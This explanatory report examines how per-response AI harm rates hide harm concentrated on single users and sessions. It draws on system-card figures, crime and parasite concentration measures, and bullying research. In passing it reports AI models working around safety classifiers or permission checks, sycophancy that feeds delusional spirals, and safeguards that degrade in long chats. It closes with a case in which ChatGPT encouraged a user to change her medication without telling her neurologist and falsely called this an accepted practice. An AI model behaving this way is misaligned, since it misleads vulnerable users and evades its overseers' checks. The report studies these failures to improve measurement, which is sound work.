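# Why average harm rates miss harm concentrated on one person

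## What a harm rate counts

A harm rate is the share of an AI model's graded responses that are harmful. AI developers publish these rates when they release a model, usually in a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what they found. Online platforms publish a similar figure, the share of all views that went to rule-breaking posts. Both figures are averages that count every response or view equally, no matter who received it. A rate can therefore be very low even when one person is harmed repeatedly.

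In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests with a scoring rule, and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or wholly on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, while the rest count a minor failure the same as a severe one.

### Response, session, user and target

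A *response* is one reply by a model to one message. A *session* is one continuous conversation between a user and a model, and usually contains many responses. The *user* is the person who types to the model. The *target* is a person other than the user whom an output names or depicts, or whom the user intends to use it against.

Suppose a student gets a chatbot to write forty insulting posts about a classmate in one conversation. Counting harmful responses gives forty. Counting sessions gives one, and so does counting users, though the user here is the person doing the harm. Counting targets also gives one, and it is the only count that includes the classmate. If the student had opened a new conversation for each post, the session count would have been forty and the other three would have stayed the same.

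Developers already publish figures in more than one of these units. In its June announcement of two models, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This per-session figure counts interventions, some of them on harmless requests. Converting it to a share of responses would require knowing how long the sessions were and how often the safeguards triggered in each. In this report, "harm rate" means the per-response figure unless another unit is named.

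### How a developer produces the figure

To calculate a harm rate, a developer grades each response in a set and divides the number graded harmful by the total. The responses can come from prompts that testers wrote, a sample of what real users typed, or a mix of the two. For GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, OpenAI took challenging requests from real use and from red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weak points. Real messages chosen for their difficulty don't represent ordinary traffic, so a set like that belongs with the hard tests.

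Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a rate calculated from test prompts. Anthropic gave the model prompts that were harmful or clearly broke its usage policy, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Each test was single-turn, with one prompt, one response and no earlier conversation. Anthropic graded whether each response helped with the harm that the prompt asked for, and published the share that did not, which it calls the harmless response rate.

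Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, give or take 0.73 points, through the API, the interface that software developers use. That leaves a harm rate of 5.33% of responses to harmful test prompts. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the model runs with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions it reads before the user's messages. It scored 99.53% there on the same test, for a harm rate of 0.47%. The underlying model was the same, but the change in setting cut the harm rate by a factor of eleven. Neither run included Anthropic's other production safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, so neither figure exactly matches what customers would encounter.

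Grading involves more judgement than a precise harm rate implies. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Many responses of this type discouraged drug use, and Anthropic's grading still flagged them for the procedural detail. A grader more sympathetic to harm reduction might have passed them, which would have lowered the rate without any change in the model. Experts also disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rating mental health responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

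Sampling real traffic avoids the artificial prompts, but worrying messages are so rare there that a detector's false alarms can outnumber the real cases it catches. If one message in 10,000 is worrying, a detector that always catches the real case but wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand will flag about eleven messages, ten of them by mistake. The measured rate will be about eleven times the true rate. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

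### Hard tests and ordinary use

Harm rates on hard prompts and in ordinary use have different denominators, and the rate on hard prompts is usually much higher. OpenAI chose its mental health test cases because they were highly likely to draw a bad response, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." On more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, its updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% is a share of those test conversations, not of all ChatGPT conversations about suicide or of its use overall.

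Anthropic also gives a figure from real work. When it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one output). This figure can't be meaningfully compared with the 5.33% because both the behaviour and the traffic are different.

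Getting from a test result to a rate in ordinary use takes a second number, the frequency of harmful requests. If a share *q* of all requests is harmful, and the model fails on a share *f* of those, then harmful responses make up

*q* × *f*

of the total, leaving aside any harm that follows from innocent requests. Put *f* at 5%. A service where one request in 1,000 is harmful will produce 50 harmful responses per million. Where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the same model will produce five. Yu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own calculation: systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they imply once real-world prevalence enters. They would have developers call the test figure an observed frequency and keep the word "probability" out of it. There is a further catch, which is that *f* has to come from harmful requests like the ones people really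 send. If the test prompts are nastier than those, the product will overstate the harm.

### One week of ChatGPT, by user and by message

The same events can produce harm rates that differ severalfold, depending on the unit counted. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of acute distress, and gave each estimate both as a share of users active in a given week and as a share of messages.

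| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

These figures count signals of distress from users, so they are not harm rates. ChatGPT may have answered every one of those users well. OpenAI gave only a relative change for the quality of answers in real traffic. It estimated that the updated model's responses on suicide and self-harm fell short of the guidelines 65% less often than before. The rate before or after the update can't be calculated from that figure.

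The definitions in the first row also differ slightly. The user figure covers people whose conversations include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The message figure also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Because the user figure is larger despite its narrower definition, using one definition for both would leave the gap at least as wide. The second row uses the same definition for both figures, but they are so small that rounding matters. An estimate of 0.01% could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about four to fifteen.

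The ratio has a simple meaning. Let *m* be the average number of messages that a user sends in the week, and let *s* be the average number of flagged messages among users who have at least one. Then

user share ÷ message share = *m* ÷ *s*.

Suppose a million people send 35 messages each. At the rates in the psychosis row, 700 of them would send 3,500 flagged messages out of 35 million, an average of five each. One flagged message is enough to count a person in the user rate, but that person's other 30 messages add to the denominator of the message rate and lower it.

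A per-user share also needs a stated time period, which a per-message share mostly does not. If a different 0.07% of a fixed population showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, about 3.6% would have shown them by the end of a year. If the same people showed them every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.07%. The share of messages with such signs could be 0.01% in both cases.

### The practical case for the average

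Developers have good reasons to keep publishing harm rates. The most obvious is that a rate measured on real traffic, multiplied by the number of responses, estimates the total number of harmful responses. If a service gives a billion responses a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, it gives 10,000 harmful responses a day. That total is the same whether the harmful responses are concentrated on a few people or spread across many. Anyone deciding how many human reviewers to hire, or whether a safeguard is worth its cost, will want that total first.

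Rates also allow a fair comparison between versions. A raw count of harmful responses rises when more people use a product, even if the model has improved. Dividing by volume corrects for that growth, and if the prompts and grading are the same, any remaining difference comes mostly from the models. OpenAI used a per-request measure this way to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. This large improvement would be hard to see in a collection of individual transcripts.

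Harm rates are comparable only when the models took the same test. Anthropic cautions that its results for older models change from one system card to the next because it updates the evaluations, so readers should compare models within a card. A model that refused every request would have a harm rate of zero, so Anthropic also reports how often a model refuses benign requests on sensitive subjects. For Fable 5.1, that rate was 0% on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. Anthropic also grades whole simulated conversations, each as a single unit, because a model can refuse at first and comply later.

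Finally, an average can show that a release has got worse. On the bare API, Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, and the gap is well outside the margins of error. Anthropic traced most of the drop to prompts about illegal substances, and smaller parts of it to disordered eating and targeted violence. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported another rate slightly below Opus 5's, again mainly because of illegal substances. A developer that looked only at its worst incidents could easily have missed a drop of one or two percentage points spread over thousands of prompts. On the chat service, claude.ai, the order on this test was reversed, with Fable 5.1 at 99.53% and Opus 5 at 98.54%.

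None of these purposes depends on who received the harm, and the harm rate doesn't show it. A log of real traffic normally ties each response to an account, so a developer could group the harmful responses by user before calculating the rate. The rate alone doesn't show whether the 10,000 harmful responses a day went to 10,000 people or to a few hundred. A set of test prompts has no users to group by. The person an output is about is even harder to identify, because they may have no account and will appear in the data only if a grader records whom the output concerned.

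## How one average can describe very different distributions of harm

Suppose two chatbot deployments each have 10,000 users, and each user receives 100 responses in a month. In both deployments, 100 of the 1,000,000 responses are harmful, so the harm rate is 0.01%. In deployment A, 100 different people receive one harmful response each. In deployment B, one person receives all 100, so every response that person gets is harmful. The example assumes that all harmful responses are equally severe and that each harms only the user who reads it.

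### Incidence, victim prevalence and concentration

Criminologists have three counts that tell such cases apart. Rogerson (2004), in *Crime Incidence, Prevalence and Concentration in NDCs*, set them out for a study of high-crime English neighbourhoods. Incidence is the number of harmful events per head of population. Victim prevalence is the share of people who suffer at least one event, and concentration is the average number of events per victim. Written as fractions, they fit together because the number of victims cancels:

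events ÷ people = (victims ÷ people) × (events ÷ victims)

incidence = victim prevalence × concentration.

This gives 0.01 harmful responses per person in both deployments, from 1% × 1 in A and 0.01% × 100 in B. Incidence is 100 times the harm rate here because everyone received 100 responses. Rogerson gives the example of an area with 100 homes and ten burglaries, where burglars may have hit one house ten times or ten houses once. Parasitologists use the same identity with different terms. *Factors associated with diversity, quantity and zoonotic potential of ectoparasites*, a study of urban mice and voles, multiplies prevalence by mean intensity to get the mean number of parasites per animal.

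Victim prevalence on its own can mislead as badly as the harm rate. If the chatbot went from deployment A one month to deployment B the next, the harm rate would stay the same, but the share of users with a harmful response would drop from 1% to 0.01%. A developer tracking only those two figures would see steady quality and 99% fewer victims. Rogerson warned of the same problem in crime figures, where a steady incidence can hide a shift from many victims to a few who each suffer many crimes, and recommended that regular audits include all three counts.

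### The average seen from a harmful event

Concentration is itself an average, so it can also hide a badly affected person. In a hypothetical deployment C, 50 people receive one harmful response each and one other person receives 50. The concentration is 100 harmful responses divided by 51 victims, or 1.96. A reader might conclude that a typical victim received about two harmful responses, but nobody received two, and one person received half of the total.

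The size-biased mean deals with this by averaging over events instead of victims. Pick one of the 100 harmful responses at random, and count how many harmful responses its recipient got in total. Someone with *x* events is *x* times as likely to come up as someone with one, so the average is

E[X²] ÷ E[X],

where X is the number of harmful events a person suffers. For deployment A the answer is 1 and for deployment B it is 100. For deployment C, half the draws land on the person with 50 and half on someone with one, which gives 25.5.

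Class sizes work the same way. If a school has one class of 90 and one of 10, the average class has 50 students, but the average student is in a class of 82, because most students are in the larger class. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) uses this class size paradox to explain why sampling from skewed distributions leads people to overestimate the average.

Ecologists have had a near-identical measure since 1967. Monte Lloyd was studying centipedes in the leaf litter of Wytham Woods, near Oxford, and wanted to know how many other centipedes a typical centipede had around it. Lloyd (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled working out the formula in an evening. With *m* for the mean number of animals per sampling square and σ² for the variance, "mean crowding" is

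*m* + σ²/*m* − 1.

The formula subtracts 1 at the end because a centipede doesn't count as crowding itself. Without that subtraction, it gives the size-biased mean. In deployment B the mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.9999, so the size-biased mean is 0.01 + 0.9999/0.01 = 100, and Lloyd's figure is 99. Readers can calculate both figures from any report that gives the mean and variance per person.

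Reiczigel, Lang and colleagues (2005), in *Properties of crowding indices and statistical tools to analyze parasite crowding data*, point out that the size-biased mean has some awkward properties, including that adding parasites can lower it. In deployment B, it would fall from 100 to 50.5 if another 100 people each received one harmful response, even though the total would double and nobody would be better off. So a developer shouldn't treat a falling size-biased mean as an improvement without also checking the total.

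Reiczigel and colleagues also show that the estimate from a sample tends to be too low. Deployment B is an extreme case, because a random audit of 100 of the 10,000 accounts would miss the one victim 99 times out of 100 and find no harm.

### Heavy use

Harm can build up on a few people even when a model treats everyone alike. Suppose each response has the same chance *p* of being harmful, independently of the others. Someone who receives *n* responses escapes all harm with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful response is

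1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, as in the example, a user's chance of getting at least one harmful response is about 1% over 100 responses and 4.9% over 500. For a user who receives 100,000 responses, or about 274 a day for a year, the chance is 99.995%, and the expected number of harmful responses is ten.

This matters because people use chatbots very unequally. Suppose 10,000 people again receive 1,000,000 responses in total, but 1,000 heavy users receive 820 each and the other 9,000 receive 20 each. The expected number of harmful responses is still 100, but 82 of them now go to a tenth of the users. Each response is as likely to be harmful for a light user as for a heavy one, so the average share of a person's responses that are harmful is 0.01% in both groups. This kind of concentration therefore shows up only in the number of harmful responses per person.

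Independent errors can't produce deployment B, though. With 100 responses each and *p* at 1 in 10,000, an average of about 99.5 people would get at least one harmful response and about 0.5 would get two or more, which is close to deployment A. The chance that any given person would get 100 harmful responses out of 100 is one in 10⁴⁰⁰. Anyone who found deployment B in a log could therefore rule out chance and look for a cause.

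### Unequal risk

The most likely cause is that *p* differs from person to person. The drop in Fable 5.1's score, for example, came mostly from prompts about illegal substances, so someone who often writes about drugs probably faces a higher risk than someone who wants help with spreadsheets. An average over both people would understate the first person's risk and overstate the second's.

The table keeps the average risk at 1 in 10,000 while concentrating the risk on fewer and fewer people, each of whom receives 100 responses. The risk is zero for everyone else.

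| People at risk | Risk per response | Expected victims | Size-biased mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.5 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1% | 63 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100 |

All four rows have an expected harm rate of 0.01%. The last column follows from a short formula. If each person's errors are independent given that person's own *p*, then

size-biased mean = 1 + (*n* − 1) × E[*p*²] ÷ E[*p*].

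If one response to a person is harmful, the chance that another response to the same person is also harmful is E[*p*²] ÷ E[*p*]. In the third row, that chance is 10%, a thousand times the average risk. A person who receives one harmful response can therefore expect 9.9 more among their other 99 responses.

Statisticians call this overdispersion: the counts vary more between people than equal risk would allow. With rare independent errors, the variance of the counts roughly equals their mean. Unequal risks push the variance above it. The beta-binomial model describes this by letting each person's *p* come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the average risk is μ, the variance of the count is

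*n*μ(1 − μ) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

where ρ runs from 0, when everyone has the same risk, to 1, when every person gets either only harmful responses or none. The term outside the square brackets is the variance under equal risk, and the brackets show how many times larger the real variance is. With 100 responses per person, a ρ of only 0.1 makes the variance 10.9 times as large.

For rare events, researchers more often use the negative binomial model. It has two parameters, the mean *m* and an exponent *k* that gets smaller as the counts become more clustered. The variance is *m* + *m*²/*k*, and Reiczigel and colleagues give the size-biased mean as *m* + *m*/*k* + 1. If *m* is 0.01, as in the example, and *k* is 0.001, about 24 people would receive the 100 harmful responses, an average of 4.2 each, and the size-biased mean would be about 11. If everyone had equal risk, about 99.5 people would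 receive them.

Neither model identifies why the counts cluster. *A graphical exploration of the relationship between parasite aggregation indices* summarises two sources of clustering in parasites, unequal acquisition and unequal susceptibility, which correspond roughly to differences in *n* and in *p*. It adds that treatment can leave the surviving parasites concentrated in fewer animals. Similarly, a safety update could lower the harm rate but leave the remaining harm more concentrated if it fixed the failures that many users meet and left those that a few meet repeatedly. Harm could also cluster because one harmful response makes the next more likely within the same conversation. This can produce the same totals per person as risks that were unequal from the start, so telling the two apart requires the order of events.

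### Lorenz curves, the Gini coefficient and the top 1%

Economists describe unequal incomes with the Lorenz curve, which criminologists also use for crime. A Lorenz curve for harm plots the cumulative share of harm against the cumulative share of people, ranked from least to most affected. If everyone suffered equally, the curve would be a diagonal line. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve, and runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one person suffers all the harm. A simpler summary is the share of all harm that falls on the most affected 1% of people.

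The best-known measures of inequality barely distinguish the two deployments in the example. The Gini coefficient is 0.99 in deployment A, where the Lorenz curve is flat at zero for the first 99% of people, and 0.9999 in deployment B. The top 1% of users, or 100 people, bear all of the harm in both deployments.

| Measure | A: 100 people, one each | B: one person, 100 | C: 50 people with one, one with 50 |
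|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Victim prevalence | 1% | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Concentration | 1 | 100 | 1.96 |
| Size-biased mean | 1 | 100 | 25.5 |
| Share borne by top 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gini, all users | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.997 |
| Gini, victims only | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Modified Gini | 0 | 0.99 | 0.735 |

Rare events always look unequally distributed. Prieto Curiel (2019) demonstrated this in *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?* by simulating 10,000 populations with different crime rates. Within each population, everyone had the same risk of crime, so a good measure should have shown no concentration. Instead, the Gini coefficient rose as crime became rarer, and at low rates the most affected 10% of people suffered all of it. Chance is enough to cause this. Even when everyone faces an average of one crime a year, 37% of people will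 suffer none in a given year.

Prieto Curiel gives an example from The Hague, where police recorded 430 sexual offences over three years across 14,375 street segments. Even if every offence had happened on a different segment, only 3% of segments would have had one, so the worst 5% had to account for all of them. Harmful AI responses are often rarer than these offences were. A statement that 1% of users bear all the harm is informative only if the number of harmful events is well above 1% of the number of users.

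Drawing the curve for victims alone shows how unevenly harm falls among them, but it misses harm concentrated on a single victim. Tseloni and Pease (2004), in *Population Inequality*, drew curves for crime in England and Wales both for the whole population and for victims alone, and used the victims-only curve to show how unevenly repeat crimes fall on victims. For most individual crime types, the whole-population curve sat almost in the corner of the graph, mainly because the crime affected so few people. The victims-only curve picks out deployment C, with a Gini of 0.48, but gives deployments A and B both a Gini of zero, because there can be no inequality among victims when there is only one. Prieto Curiel objects to using victims-only curves at all, and likens it to declaring that South Africa has reached income equality after looking only at its richest 10%.

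The modified Gini in the last row does better here. It replaces the population with the largest number of victims the events could have had, which is 100 in this example. It gives 0 for deployment A, 0.735 for C and 0.99 for B. But in Prieto Curiel's simulations it fell as crime became rarer, which is the opposite error to the ordinary Gini's. It therefore isn't safe for comparing two months with different harm rates. Another measure came closest to the ideal. It estimates how risk varies between people and then takes the Gini of those estimated risks, so that random luck doesn't count as inequality.

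A developer with per-user counts could get much of the same protection with less effort by calculating how many victims to expect if all users faced equal risk, then comparing that with the number observed. In the example, the expected number is 99.5, while deployment A has 100 victims and deployment B has one.

### When the same total does more damage

How damage grows with repetition determines whether the two deployments cause different total damage. If *h*(*x*) is the damage to a person who suffers *x* harmful events, with *h*(0) = 0, then total damage is 100 × *h*(1) in deployment A and *h*(100) in deployment B.

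If every event adds the same damage, the two totals are equal, and total damage is proportional to the harm rate times the number of responses.

If each further event hurts more than the last, *h* is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function's outputs is at least as large as its output at the average input. If a person has a 1/100 chance of suffering 100 harmful events and otherwise suffers none, the average number of events is one, and the inequality gives *h*(100)/100 ≥ *h*(1). Then *h*(100) ≥ 100 × *h*(1), so Deployment B does at least as much damage as A. If damage grows with the square of the number of events, B does 10,000 units of damage and A does 100. In that special case, the damage per event equals the size-biased mean.

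If people become hardened, so that each later event adds less damage, the inequality reverses and spreading the harm is worse in total. For example, if damage grows as the square root of the number of events, deployment B does 10 units of damage while A still does 100. The person in B still suffers ten times as much as anyone in A, and people may reasonably disagree about how much weight that deserves beyond its contribution to the total.

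Damage may also follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening. Suppose the first nine harmful responses a person receives do no damage, the tenth does one unit, and any after that do no more. Deployment A would do no damage and Deployment B would do one unit. The worst arrangement would lie between them, with ten people receiving ten harmful responses each, and would do ten units of damage.

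### Evidence from repeated bullying

The closest thing to evidence on the shape of *h* comes from research on bullying among young people. This research covers peers rather than chatbots, and it mostly counts days or broad categories rather than single messages. In nearly all of it, more bullying goes with worse outcomes. That alone doesn't determine the shape of *h*, because total harm can keep rising even as each further event adds less.

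Bowes, Joinson and colleagues (2015), in *Peer victimisation during adolescence and its impact on depression in early adulthood*, provide some of the better evidence that repeated bullying does disproportionate harm. They asked British children about bullying at age 13 and assessed depression at 18, with both measures available for 3,898 people. Depression affected 5.5% of those who had reported no bullying, 7.1% of occasional victims (1.6 percentage points more) and 14.8% of frequent victims (9.3 points more). After they adjusted for family background, earlier problems and low mood at 13, occasional victims had 1.08 times the unbullied group's odds of depression, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect, while frequent victims still had 2.32 times the odds.

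That looks convex, but Bowes and colleagues tested for a curve and found little evidence of one (P = 0.07). They tested whether the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line, and a straight line on that scale still curves upwards in ordinary risk when the risk is low. Their adjusted trend multiplies the odds by 1.08 for each point on a 25-point bullying score. Starting from a 5.5% risk, ten points on one child would add about 1.4 times as much depression as one point on each of ten children. The score is also a poor count of incidents. Answering "at least once per week" on one item could mean dozens of incidents in six months and still add only a few points, so damage could curve upwards with the score but not with the number of incidents.

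Other cohorts also link longer exposure to bullying with more depression. *Is bullying in adolescence associated with the development of depressive symptoms* followed people to age 28 and found the strongest association among those who reported being bullied at both 15 and 18. But the association began to appear even among those who reported being bullied only once or twice in six months at 15, which is evidence against a threshold below which bullying is harmless. *Longitudinal Evidence on Peer Victimisation and Persistent Mental Health Outcomes in Youth*, a systematic review, also reports that depression increases the longer bullying persists.

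Large surveys of pupils suggest that harm levels off as bullying becomes more frequent. In a study of adolescents in 48 countries by Koyanagi's team, bullied pupils were about three times as likely as others to report a suicide attempt, and those bullied on more than 20 of the past 30 days were 5.51 times as likely (Medical Xpress, 2019). According to Psychiatric News (2019), nearly 6% of unbullied pupils and 33% of the most bullied reported an attempt. About 30% of all pupils reported bullying and nearly 11% reported an attempt, which implies a rate of roughly 22% across all bullied pupils. The average victim therefore had about 60% of the extra risk of the most bullied.

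Most victims were bullied on far fewer than 20 days. In *Associations of bullying victimisation in different frequencies and types with suicidal behaviours*, Fei, Tian and colleagues (2022) studied 151,184 pupils in 40 low- and middle-income countries. They found that fewer pupils were bullied at higher frequencies, and that suicidal behaviour was more common among those bullied more often. They used the same World Health Organization survey programme as Koyanagi's team, so the two results are not independent.

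In *Sadness, hopelessness and suicide attempts in bullying*, Newman, Alexander and Rovers (2023) analysed 70,451 responses from pupils in Iowa. Compared with pupils who had received no threatening or hurtful electronic messages in the past 30 days, the odds of a suicide attempt were 1.35 times as high for pupils who had received one, 1.70 times for three to five, and 1.61 times for 11 or more. The odds of prolonged sadness or hopelessness rose more steadily with social exclusion, from 1.26 times as high after one episode to 2.21 times after 11 or more. But even with at least 11 times as many episodes, the increase in odds was less than five times as large.

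The Iowa figures have serious weaknesses. Newman and colleagues put all ten types of bullying into one model, so each figure shows what one type adds after accounting for the other nine, and someone who receives 11 hurtful messages has probably suffered several other types as well. The mental health questions covered the past year but the bullying questions covered only the past month, so some suicide attempts must have come before the bullying. Pupils who reported religious mockery 11 or more times also had about half the odds of a suicide attempt compared with those who reported none, which is hard to believe.

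Some evidence fits a straight-line relationship between exposure and harm. *Does Timing Matter?* compared children by the number of life stages, from none to three, in which their families had experienced partner violence. Girls' emotional problems rose roughly in step with the number of stages. Boys' emotional problems rose up to two stages but dropped at three.

Research on how people react to stress could explain either shape. In *Bullying victimization and stress sensitivity in help-seeking youth*, heavily bullied young people reacted more strongly to minor daily stress than those with little exposure, as sensitisation would predict. *The Trauma of Peer Abuse* describes an experiment on social exclusion in which people with a history of victimisation had a weaker skin response but more intense feelings. According to *Chronic Unpredictable Mild Stress Model of Depression*, animals' hormonal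 response shrinks when the same stressor is repeated and grows when a new one arrives. By analogy, 100 copies of one insult might do less damage than 100 different ones, even though a harm rate would count them equally.

On balance, the evidence doesn't justify assuming that each further event does more harm than the last, and the surveys weakly suggest that the first few events do the most damage each. None of these studies measured damage event by event up to anywhere near 100 events, so we can't use them to rank deployments A and B by total damage.

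Being the only victim may also make the harm worse, however many events that person suffers. Yun and Juvonen (2020), in *Navigating the Healthy Context Paradox*, surveyed 1,373 pupils in 54 South Korean classrooms. Across the whole sample, pupils who were bullied more reported more depressive symptoms, and the link was stronger in classrooms where bullying was less common. Earlier studies in the Netherlands and Finland had found the same pattern. The usual explanation is that victims who see nobody else in their position are more likely to blame themselves. If so, *h* depends on how many other people suffer as well as on *x*, and deployment B does harm that counting one person's events would miss. However, the survey measured pupils only once and relied on self-reports, and classmates can see how others are treated, which chatbot users usually can't. The person in deployment B might not know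 that the other 9,999 users had no trouble, and could just as easily assume that everyone gets the same responses.

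## Harm that builds up in one user's conversations

A chatbot bases each reply on what it and the user have already written, so calculations that assume independent errors don't hold within one person's conversations. One bad reply can make another more likely, which concentrates harm on people who have already been harmed.

### How earlier messages change later ones

Each time a user sends a message, the model receives the conversation so far, including its own replies, and writes the next reply. If the model praised a far-fetched theory on turn 5, that praise is part of its input on turn 6, and more praise fits that input better than a retraction would.

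Two numbers are enough to show what this does to a harm rate. Let *a* be the chance of a harmful response straight after a harmless one, and *b* the chance straight after a harmful one. In the long run, the harm rate is

*a* ÷ (*a* + 1 − *b*),

and harmful responses come in unbroken runs with an average length of 1 ÷ (1 − *b*). If errors are independent, *a* and *b* are equal, and at 1 in 10,000 almost every harmful response stands alone. Now let *b* be 0.9 and *a* be 1 in 100,000. The harm rate is still 0.01%, but the average run is ten responses long, and within a session all ten go to the same person. A single-turn test has no earlier responses, so it measures something close to *a* and would put the harm rate ten times too low.

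Starting a new session doesn't always clear the history. ChatGPT can refer to a user's previous conversations, which makes consistent safeguards harder to maintain, as THE Journal noted in *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). Users also carry history over by hand. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one conversation after another.

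The user changes too. Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users and flatter them, which can gradually strengthen a belief. Suppose someone gives a pet theory a 10% chance of being right, and thinks a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. By Bayes' rule, each agreement doubles the odds that the theory is right. Five agreements raise this person's confidence from 10% to 78%, and ten raise it to 99%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with any theory, its replies were not evidence, and the person's confidence should have stayed at 10%.

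In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a formal model of such a spiral and varied how sycophantic the simulated chatbot was. They found that sycophancy can cause the spiral even in a user who follows the rules of probability perfectly. The model can't be used to estimate how often sycophancy causes such spirals.

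Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. A test that graded only the first reply would miss the later failure.

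Two months later, OpenAI announced results from a new set of long conversations, based on real scenarios and chosen because models were likely to fail them. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. That is a good result on hard cases, but the announcement didn't specify whether the rate was per conversation or per response. If 5% of conversations contained a failure, 95% were safe throughout. But if each response had an independent 5% chance of failing, only about 8% of 50-response conversations would have been safe throughout.

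### Measuring a session and a user

A per-session measure gives one result for a whole conversation. Suppose a grader scores each response from 0 (fine) to 3 (severe) and counts a score of 2 or more as harmful. The simplest measure is whether the session contains *any harmful response*. The *worst response* is the highest score in the session. The *direction of change* is whether scores rise or fall across turns. A rough way to measure this is to subtract the average score in the first half of the session from the average in the second half.

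| Session | Scores in order | Harm rate | Any harmful response | Worst response | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | 0 0 3 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 10% | Yes | 3 | −0.6 |
| Deteriorates | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 3 | 10% | Yes | 3 | +1.4 |
| Drifts | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0% | No | 1 | +1.0 |

Only the direction of change distinguishes the first two sessions. In one, the model made a single bad mistake and recovered, while in the other it was still getting worse when the user left. The third session has a harm rate of zero, and the direction of change is the only warning sign. Ten responses are too few to establish a trend in one session, so this measure works best averaged over many sessions. Longer sessions are also more likely to include a harmful response, so comparing sessions on "any harmful response" is fair only when they are of similar length.

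None of these measures helps if the grader sees each response by itself and scores it 0. Advice to eat 200 fewer calories a day would pass on its own. Ten such replies to the same person, each starting from the new, lower figure, would reduce a diet of 2,000 calories a day to zero. To catch that, the grader has to read the earlier conversation and judge the combined effect of the replies.

Per-user measures apply the same three ideas to all of a person's sessions over a stated period, such as four weeks. A developer would report the share of users who received at least one harmful response, the worst response each user received, and whether each user's scores rose from week to week. If the dieter started a new session for each question, every session would look fine and only the per-user record would show the sequence. A developer should also record how many harmful responses each user received,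 which the share of users doesn't show.

These measures require a log that links sessions to an account for weeks, which many users would rather a company didn't keep. People who share an account or use several will also distort the counts.

### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026, aged 31, after using ChatGPT to plan how to come off her epilepsy medicine. Teddy Rosenbluth of the New York Times reported the case that October, and The Straits Times reprinted the article as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). The New York Times obtained Wan's complete chat logs, from February 2023 until her death. She and ChatGPT exchanged more than 270,000 messages in those three years, according to a detailed Chinese account of the article, 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026).

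In 2025 Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week, sometimes chatting for hours late into the night. That comes to over 200 messages a day and about 78,000 for the year. If ChatGPT replied once to each, 2025 accounts for more than half of the three-year total.

Wan had been on medical leave from Amazon since 2021, and her illness had left her increasingly isolated. She first asked ChatGPT about relationships, health insurance and disability benefits. Over time she came to see it as a friend, and she called her parents in China less often. She then began asking about medication, starting with an antidepressant. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, agreed to a change but thought the dose she proposed was too low to work. ChatGPT suggested that she let him prescribe what he thought best and then choose her own starting dose. When she asked whether she could do this without telling him, ChatGPT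 said yes and described it as a practice some doctors quietly accept. Medical professionals told the Times they had never heard of such a practice.

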